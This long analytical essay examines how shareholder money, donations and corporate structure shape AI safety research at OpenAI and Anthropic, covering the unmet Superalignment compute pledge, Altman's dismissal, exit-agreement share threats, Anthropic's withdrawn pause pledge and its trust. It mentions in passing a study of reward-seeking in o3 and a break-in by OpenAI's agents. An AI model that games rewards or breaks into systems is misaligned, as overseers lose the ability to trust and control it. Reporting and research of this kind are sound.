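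The worry is that people who own Anthropic shares will fund the organisations that judge Anthropic. These donors might sincerely prefer funding research that helps developers build powerful AI safely over funding campaigns to stop its development. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* suggests that groups that test models would be well funded and that groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, would receive little. The head of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. A refusal isn't good evidence of that, because Coefficient turns down many proposals. Transformer, which reported the accusation, gets most of its money from Coefficient.

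Donations of shares create a more direct conflict of interest. A charity that holds Anthropic stock, or expects to receive some, loses money when the price falls. A fall from about $95 to $87.64 in the first days of trading cut the estimated value of the company's and employees' commitments by $12 billion. A charity can avoid this problem by selling donated shares immediately, but it can't sell shares it hasn't yet received. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and the founders haven't decided who will get the money or when. Every organisation that hopes for some of the money therefore has some reason, even if it never receives anything, to stay on good terms with them.

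Nonprofits handle the conflict in different ways. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with on major risk decisions. Epoch AI accepts money from large developers. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from developers' employees.

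There is also evidence that wealth from AI can support critics of the industry. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, yet his priorities as a donor include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could reduce the value of an AI company. Coefficient has recommended more than $70 million in grants to Redwood Research, which supplied one of the independent investigators of a break-in by OpenAI's agents.

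### Government money

Governments don't own shares in these companies as founders do, and they can fund work that no donor likes. In October 2026 Britain announced about £600 million ($800 million) in funding, mostly to defend against health and security threats from AI. The plans include £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an extra £120 million for AISI.

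Companies also contribute to the public programmes. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will offer the biosecurity part of the British plan up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Credits cost a company less than their face value and encourage researchers to build their work around the company's products. The UK AI Security Institute also runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund that has awarded its first 60 grants. OpenAI provides £5.6 million of this, about a fifth, and other backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Because a public body runs the programme, no single company should be able to choose the research questions, but a company could still decline to contribute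 again.

### The case for taking the money

Defenders of these arrangements can ask who else would pay. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed almost ten times as much to AI safety as the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million). If nonprofits refused all money from people with AI shares, many studies would never happen, and the companies would face less outside scrutiny. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want universities to cut their ties with industry either, because collaboration gives researchers data they couldn't otherwise get.

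Defenders can also point out that other people can check sponsored work. If a paper on a publicly available model includes its code, a sceptic can rerun the experiment, whoever paid for it. This is a good answer to the charge that sponsored results are false, but a weaker one to the charge that sponsors influence which questions researchers ask, because nobody can rerun an experiment that was never funded. Many of the tobacco council's papers would have passed any check, and the drug companies' trials did pass the usual ones.

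Funders with different interests would help more with that problem. Coefficient itself argued for this in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), and asked others to correct its "blind spots". Donors with AI shares could also make large, irrevocable one-time grants, so that recipients wouldn't need to please them to get a renewal. Over the next few years, outsiders will be able to compare the funding of groups that test models for developers with that of groups that call for binding limits on developers. If the second kind fell far behind in funding despite producing work of similar quality, and the gap appeared mostly where AI shareholders supplied the money, the critics' worry would have much better support than it has now.

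## OpenAI's promised computing power and its nonprofit control

OpenAI's founders tried to avoid this kind of conflict of interest by setting it up in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, with no shareholders to enrich. By 2017 they doubted that donations would be enough to compete with Google. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes their talks about a for-profit subsidiary. Under one plan, Elon Musk would have held a majority interest and chosen four of twelve directors, while Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would have had one seat each. The founders never agreed on it, and Musk left the board in 2018.

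OpenAI created a subsidiary in 2019 with a cap on profits. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and another $10 billion in 2023. Donors had given the nonprofit about $130 million in total, roughly 1 percent of what Microsoft invested.

Those figures are the best support for the company's defence of its structure. Altman testified in May 2026 that only a for-profit could have raised enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). This seems right if OpenAI was going to build frontier models. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, questioned whether it needed to. She testified that the company needed huge computing power for commercial products, but that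 this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Without frontier models of its own, however, OpenAI would have had the same trouble studying them that universities have.

### The 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that such AI could cause human extinction and admitted that the company had no way to control it. OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" to this work over the next four years.

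About six people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reset each quarter, and OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power delayed its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

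Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", so there is good evidence that the team ran short. It is harder to show that OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. One source listed several possible readings. To see how much they differ, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power a year when it made the pledge and doubled that every year, reaching 800 units in the fourth.

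| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all computing power over the four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
| 5 percent every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| 1 percent a year, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 1.3% |

The words "to date" limit the base to 100 units, so alignment gets only about a twentieth of the total even on the most generous reading. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 and still been on schedule. That reading is the least useful for safety. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a lab dividing its computing power and finds that safety research should come early, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later danger.

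Outsiders could not settle the matter because they did not know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 or how much it then used for alignment. Even an inspector with full access to the company's records would have had to decide what counted toward the pledge. OpenAI said in its announcement that it expected "many teams to contribute", so it could have included work done elsewhere in the company. Gan points out that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that safety research is harder to tell from capability research because some work is both. Outsiders could check such a pledge if the company gave an amount for each quarter, specified which projects qualified and let an auditor read the usage logs.

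### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Five days later he was set to return, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. One of the three, Tasha McCauley, later testified that she had thought OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors".

The directors' main complaint was that they couldn't trust Altman. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever testified under oath that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but thought it impossible until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. Another director, Helen Toner, testified that there was "no one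 single cause", and cited Altman's lack of candour and his resistance to board oversight, according to Fortune (2026).

Safety came into the dispute through one of the alleged lies, about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before an internal safety board. Sutskever heard this from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He admitted that he had not checked it with the other people involved and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal was caused by a breakdown in trust, not by worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, but they fit the directors' testimony fairly well.

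Money explains how the dispute ended better than why it began. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make employees work for his successor, and without them the nonprofit would have controlled very little.

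OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. The idea resembled a promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to human-level AI first, and to help it instead. But most of the staff plainly did not want a mission that might require them to give up the company.

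It is impossible to say how much of their revolt was about shares and how much was about loyalty to Altman, because both motives favored his return. Money alone does not explain Sutskever's conduct. He held shares when he voted to dismiss Altman, and testified that he was not worried about losing them. He said he later backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) puts his stake at about $7 billion in May 2026, and he believed that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His criticism of Altman went against his financial interest, which makes it more credible. He also criticized the board, calling its process rushed and its members inexperienced. The board might have lasted longer than five days if it had checked its evidence and explained its decision to the staff.

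### The end of the Superalignment team

Sutskever never went back to work after Altman's return, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's trouble getting chips grew worse in those months because it had lost the one member with enough influence to argue for them, which would mean that a public promise about human extinction depended on one executive's standing. Another source said the shortage had been there from the start, in which case OpenAI was neglecting the promise even while Sutskever, the team's leader, sat on its board.

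Leike resigned two days after Sutskever left, and the company then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever said under oath that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, and he later founded one. Only Leike's reason supports the critics. He joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month, but his account of the shortage matches what Kahn heard from the others.

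Altman and Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They wanted to rely more on testing models under development and less on theories about how to make future ones safe. Many researchers with no stake in OpenAI agree with that approach. It also favours the safety work a company needs before it can release a product, which fits the critics' first prediction. Altman and Brockman did not explain what had happened to the 20 percent.

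OpenAI's need for capital doesn't directly explain why it broke the pledge either. The pledge covered computing power that the company had already secured, so it could have kept the promise without raising more money. But it would have had fewer of those chips for running ChatGPT or training the next model. This fits the critics' second prediction, that companies under competition cut safety work that reduces revenue or takes time, although nobody has published the internal discussions that would show why managers refused the team's requests.

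### Shares in exchange for silence

Some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company or acknowledge that the ban existed. The company could take back the shares of anyone who broke the agreement, and it told employees they would also lose their shares if they refused to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, refused. He said the shares he expected to forfeit made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

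The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that he had signed and that gave OpenAI similar powers. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Within about a week of the first report, the company said it would not cancel anyone's earned shares and began releasing former employees from the ban.

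This is the most direct evidence from OpenAI for the critics' third prediction, that embarrassing findings stay unpublished. The company had threatened a financial penalty for criticism, which could keep researchers quiet even if it was never imposed. If few former employees complained about safety before May 2024, it is hard to tell, because of the threat, whether they had few complaints or could not afford to lose the money.

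### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The new company would have run the business, leaving the nonprofit with shares and charitable projects. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in the states where it is based and incorporated. After discussions with them, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

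The company completed the revised plan that October. It removed the cap on profits, renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation and divided the shares as follows.

| Holder | Stake in October 2025 | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | about 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years | appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
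| Microsoft | about 27%, worth about $135 billion | appoints no directors, but has rights to use OpenAI's technology until 2032 and a contract to sell it $250 billion of computing services |
| Current and former staff, and other investors | about 47% | appoint no directors, but staff can leave and investors can decline to put in more money |

The two attorneys general attached conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety and security committee can require changes to a model or stop its release. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on the board. Within a year, the foundation had to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board. OpenAI must also notify the states before it makes significant changes to its governance.

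These rules are stricter than the ordinary duties of a public benefit corporation. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say such companies have wide leeway in how they measure the good they do. Shareholders can't easily sue OpenAI's directors for putting safety first when two states have ordered them to.

But the 2023 board failed even though it had the legal powers it needed. Employees can still leave and investors can still withhold money, and the foundation now has a large financial interest too. By May 2026 OpenAI's lawyers put the value of the foundation's stake at $200 billion. If the safety committee stopped a release and the company lost a tenth of its value, the foundation would lose $20 billion. It might accept the loss, since its purpose is the mission and it would still be one of the richest charities in the world. Its directors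 would still have to explain to thousands of employees why their shares had also fallen.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that the nonprofit had also given up significant value in both the 2023 Microsoft deal and the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it received in return. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit lacked the money to pursue any part of its mission, Schizer answered only that it could have had more. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, and his opinion assumed that they would prove their version of the facts.

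### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had betrayed a charity to enrich themselves, with Microsoft's help. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled, according to Michigan Public (2026). On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury took two hours to reject his claims. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury found he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and the judge agreed.

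The two sides disagreed about when the time limit for suing began. According to Daily Journal, OpenAI pointed to the creation of its for-profit arm in 2019, while Musk said the breach was complete only when Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on profit. Because the verdict rested on timing, the jury never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. It was also not asked whether the company had been careless, since the judge had told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. PBS reported that Musk said he would appeal.

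The verdict therefore doesn't help in judging OpenAI. The testimony is more useful, though Musk owns a competitor and had once considered controlling OpenAI himself. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no shares in OpenAI. At the trial, however, Musk's lawyers listed OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman did have a stake, including the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. Stakes like these can let a chief executive profit from OpenAI's growth without owning any of it.

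### A postponed share sale

OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September, Altman ruled out going public that year, saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an ill-advised moment (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). He added that the company had put up with its complicated structure precisely so that it could make decisions against its shareholders' interests.

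If safety was the real reason for the delay, OpenAI gave up something valuable for it without being forced to, but the company also had other reasons to wait. Dina had reported in June, in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026), that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Ma notes that markets were unsettled and that SpaceX's shares had fallen quickly after an early jump. OpenAI also kept looking for private money. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that it sought $30 billion in September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then cut this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had hoped. As of 1 December, it had not completed the smaller round and expected to go public in the first half of 2027.

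Both private targets were above $1 trillion, so the valuation Altman reportedly wanted no longer looks like the obstacle, unless he doubted that public investors would pay that much. Postponing a share sale doesn't slow research. It may spare OpenAI some pressure from the stock market, but employees and private investors were the ones who defeated the board in 2023.

### Safety work since 2024, and the part money played

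OpenAI has not replaced Superalignment with another single team. In late 2024 it closed its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of human-level AI and of concentrated power, and Campbell left because she saw no other job there where she could do that work. A smaller Mission Alignment team lasted from 2024 until February 2026. Under the company's safety framework, several groups now do alignment research and test new models, and the foundation's safety and security committee oversees this work.

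By the Future of Life Institute's count, OpenAI was still publishing research on extreme risks in early 2026 at about its 2024 rate. The study of reward-seeking in o3 addressed a problem the Superalignment team might well have taken up. OpenAI has less reason to support research on Campbell's old subject, whether a few companies will hold too much power, because it has no obvious use in a product and its conclusions could be awkward for OpenAI as one of those companies.

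To separate the effect of money from other causes, we can ask which of these events could have happened at a laboratory with no investors or shares. Directors of a university institute might also dismiss a leader they thought dishonest. A state laboratory in a race might also deny computing power to a long-term safety team, so competition could explain what happened to the pledge as much as profit does. The exit agreements could not have existed at a laboratory without shares, because they worked by threatening people's shares. The staff revolt of November 2023 would probably have been smaller if employees had not had a share sale to save and a rich partner offering them all jobs, and the board might have survived it.

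## Anthropic's pause pledge, its trust and its sale of shares

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, intending it to put safety first. They made it a public benefit corporation, promised to stop building stronger models if its safeguards fell behind, and gave the power to choose directors to a trust with no stake in the profits. Anthropic is therefore the hardest test for the critics' argument, because if owners' interests prevail even there, they would probably prevail at any frontier developer.

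### The promise to stop

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels, which matched models' capabilities with the safeguards they would need. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its safety procedures.

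Suppose tests had shown that Anthropic's next model would help a biology student make a dangerous germ, and the filters for blocking such requests weren't ready. The pledge made no exception for competition, so Anthropic would have had to stop until they were ready, even if OpenAI and Google carried on. No outsider could have forced it to pause, because the company decided for itself what the tests showed and whether its safeguards were good enough.

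On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the pledge. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should have to do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the measures in the second list "unilaterally".

| What the AI could do | Anthropic's own plan | What Anthropic thinks every developer should have to show |
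|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep filters, access controls and security at least as strong as its existing ones | Neither users nor thieves become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help experts make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend the same protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Even well-funded attackers are unlikely to defeat the safeguards or steal the model |
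| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Ambitious security projects, records of all critical development work, alignment tests, and risk reports that outsiders review | State-backed thieves and the company's own staff, including its chief executive, could not use the model for catastrophic harm, and the model is unlikely to cause such harm by itself |

The two lists differ most in the last row. Anthropic expects to meet its own standard for the simpler weapons, but for AI that accelerates research it offers a programme of work without guaranteeing that the result will be safe. It also published a separate roadmap with goals that it described as "not hard commitments".

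### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic's main reason for no longer binding itself to pause was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* includes a statement in which the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive didn't think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member preferred responding flexibly to binding the company in advance.

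The race models partly support this reasoning, since a single cautious lab achieves little in them. But in Gan's scenario, a lab that slowed down alone still made a catastrophe somewhat less likely, whereas Anthropic says pausing alone might make the world less safe. That could be true if Anthropic's research and example do more for safety than the extra time a pause would provide. Almost any company can persuade itself that the world needs it in the lead, so Anthropic is poorly placed to judge this.

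According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything, and many now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety but not to do anything that would interfere much with its business plans.

The critics' best point is that Anthropic gave up the pledge before keeping it had required any sacrifice. Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge in 2023, and a promise to pause was valuable only because it would apply when those rivals kept going. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Its decision supports the second prediction, that companies facing competition cut costly safety measures, and shows how easily a company can rewrite a promise. Anthropic revised the policy four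 more times between April and July 2026.

In the company's defence, withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than leaving it in place and breaking it in a crisis. Version 3.0 also added a duty to publish a risk report every three to six months, which the company aims to have outsiders review. And Anthropic wrote that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all frontier developers, though a company risks little by favouring regulation in general.

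Anthropic still promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. According to *The pause Anthropic deleted*, it would also pause if its leaders decided both that it was the front-runner and that the danger had become material. The front-runner condition makes some sense, because a leader can wait more easily than a company in third place. But a company in a close race can nearly always find a reason to think it isn't clearly ahead.

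### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, describes an unusual division between owning the company and controlling it.

| Class | Who holds it | General vote | Share of profits | Special powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% | Yes | None |
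| F (a single share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% | No | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None | Yes | None |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No | None |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can fill those seats by themselves. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites the final prospectus as showing that Amazon has 14.6 percent of the stock and Google 13.4 percent, before counting extra shares that the banks could buy. Neither company can take part in the general vote.

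Founders therefore dominate shareholder votes at Anthropic, as they do at Meta and SpaceX, but no single Anthropic founder does. If most of the remaining founders can't agree, the founders' votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Issuing more Class A shares doesn't reduce the founders' 50.1 percent of the vote.

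The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals, and sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote. Anthropic describes them as "financially disinterested", with expertise in subjects that include AI safety and national security. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. In October, Kahn (2026) reported the newest appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

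The founders helped choose the first trustees and still have a small formal role. The trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before making appointments. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent, but it exempts companies where one holder chooses most of the directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee.

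### Who could delay a dangerous model?

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model and its safety researchers want three more months to test it. If the model would have raised revenue by a tenth, the delay would cost the company about $1.7 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate of sales. The delay might also lower Anthropic's share price. A 5 percent fall would cost shareholders $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation the company expected before its sale of shares.

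If the executives wanted to wait, hardly anyone could stop them. Ordinary shareholders could complain or sell their shares, but they couldn't elect a director against the founders' wishes. Amazon and Google couldn't vote on it at all. This is a strength of the structure. OpenAI's board also had legal control in 2023, but the company's chief executive opposed the board.

If the executives wanted to release the model, the four directors elected by the trust could outvote the other three, but they would first have to learn about the problem and insist on deciding it. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit mandate for executives to defer to the board on such a release. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive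 of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI's safety committee has clearer authority, because it can halt a release even when a model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

The directors might also side with the executives against the trustees. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI, so it would have to replace directors and wait for the new ones to act, and the model might be on sale by then. Before the prospectus appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could also block certain important decisions, under rules Anthropic had not disclosed.

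The trust also loses its majority on the board if one of its four seats is empty. As loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one was empty in early October. The other six directors could have split three against three, and the chief executive would have broken the tie under the charter then in force.

### How to get rid of the trust

The founders and shareholders can dissolve the trust. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that this requires approval from all seven co-founders and a majority of the shareholders who can vote. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, said a dispute over delaying a model might lead the founders and employees to "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus the same way.

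Any one founder could prevent this by refusing. Seven people who have worked together for years might well agree about a commercial emergency, but they would be less likely to agree if one of them thought the model was dangerous. The trustees can't be sure that a founder would refuse, however, and they have a reason to avoid fights because others can abolish their body. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and relying on the founders is also a gamble on their character.

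Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once most of them have left and their special share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms. Only about a third of the seats will be up for election at a time, which makes a hostile takeover harder. If the trust's share ended up with someone who had no duty to humanity, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit. Over time, control should pass from the founders towards the trust, unless the founders abolish the trust first.

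### Pressure without votes

A company that can resist its shareholders can still need money. Zinner puts Anthropic's long-term commitments at about $900 billion, almost all for computing power and infrastructure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases in the October filing. About $70.7 billion of the total commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026.

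In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, a pace that would bring in about $67 billion over a full year. That would not quite cover the next year's commitments, even if the company had no other costs. The much larger losses in the headlines were mostly an accounting effect. Mowshowitz explains that as Anthropic's value rose, the company had to record an $80 billion loss on notes that would convert into shares.

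Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the November sales, and Mowshowitz calculated that it already had $131 billion. Together these sums would cover three and a half years of payments at the coming year's rate, even with no income from customers. Anthropic could therefore afford a pause of several months, during which it could keep selling its existing models. But the $900 billion equals more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace, so Anthropic would have to grow to pay it and could not hold back permanently unless it could cancel or resell much of that capacity.

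Some of Anthropic's suppliers have also become shareholders. Alongside the public sale, seven companies bought $26 billion of non-voting shares. Five of them, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, already supplied Anthropic with chips or computing power, some of it through partners. The other two, Micron and TSMC Partners, are in the wider chip industry. Broadcom provides equipment, offers loans to help pay for it, and now owns about $1 billion of the stock. AMD paid $2.5 billion for its shares and may buy another $2.5 billion as Anthropic receives and uses more AMD chips.

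The AMD agreement shows how pressure can work without anyone making a threat. If Anthropic slowed down and needed fewer chips, it would reach the milestones and get the money later. Zinner stresses that the existence of such contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. A supplier can also have conflicting interests. Google would lose as a shareholder and supplier if Anthropic paused, but Google DeepMind would gain time to win Anthropic's customers.

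A financial failure would also do harm well beyond these companies. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) points out that people bear some of the risk of an AI downturn even if they own no AI stocks. This is another externality, and it means that governments, too, would find a pause harder to welcome.

The employees may be the strongest source of pressure, as they were at OpenAI. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of equity, an average of about $44 million each. A 10 percent fall in the share price would cost the average employee more than $4 million on paper. But many employees joined because they cared about safety, and some might resign over a reckless release. OpenAI's staff mostly had to choose between their company and a board that hadn't explained itself, so Anthropic's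 staff might react differently if their own colleagues presented evidence of danger.

Anthropic's founders each held a stake worth more than $20 billion. Together they sold 23.65 million shares in the offering, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). At $83 a share, that comes to nearly $2 billion, or an average of $280 million each. That is enough to live in luxury whatever happens to the stock, so personal greed is a weak explanation for anything they do next. They have promised most of their wealth to charity, which may give them a selfless reason to want a high share price.

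### Can anyone enforce the public benefit?

Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get.

This status mainly protects directors who want to do good. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered the public's interests. An Anthropic director who delayed a model would likewise have a good answer to an investor who objected.

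It does much less to make unwilling directors act. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and in a listed company they need shares worth at least $2 million, or 2 percent of the company if that is less. At the offer price, $2 million buys about 24,000 Anthropic shares. A charity could raise that much and sue, but people harmed by a model could not sue over this duty unless they owned enough stock. The directors would usually win if they had informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a sensible person might approve.

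Courts have had few chances to apply these rules to big companies. The listed public benefit corporations include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software firm Veeva, all much smaller than Anthropic. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. She also said that people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe their work is good for humanity, and a board that believed this could release almost anything with a clear conscience.

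In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026), a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compares Google, an ordinary company, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest" because they have to raise so much money. This seems right as a general tendency, but "any" is too strong. Anthropic has sometimes turned down money, though its leaders chose to do so and no court or shareholder forced them to.

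### AI that speeds up its own development

The last row of Anthropic's table has already become relevant. Under version 3.0, the threshold applied once the company determined that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the danger from automated research was still low, based partly on a survey of its own staff.

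In its May review, the testing group METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had too few respondents and badly framed questions, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic's argument also did not account for the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on evidence that the public couldn't see.

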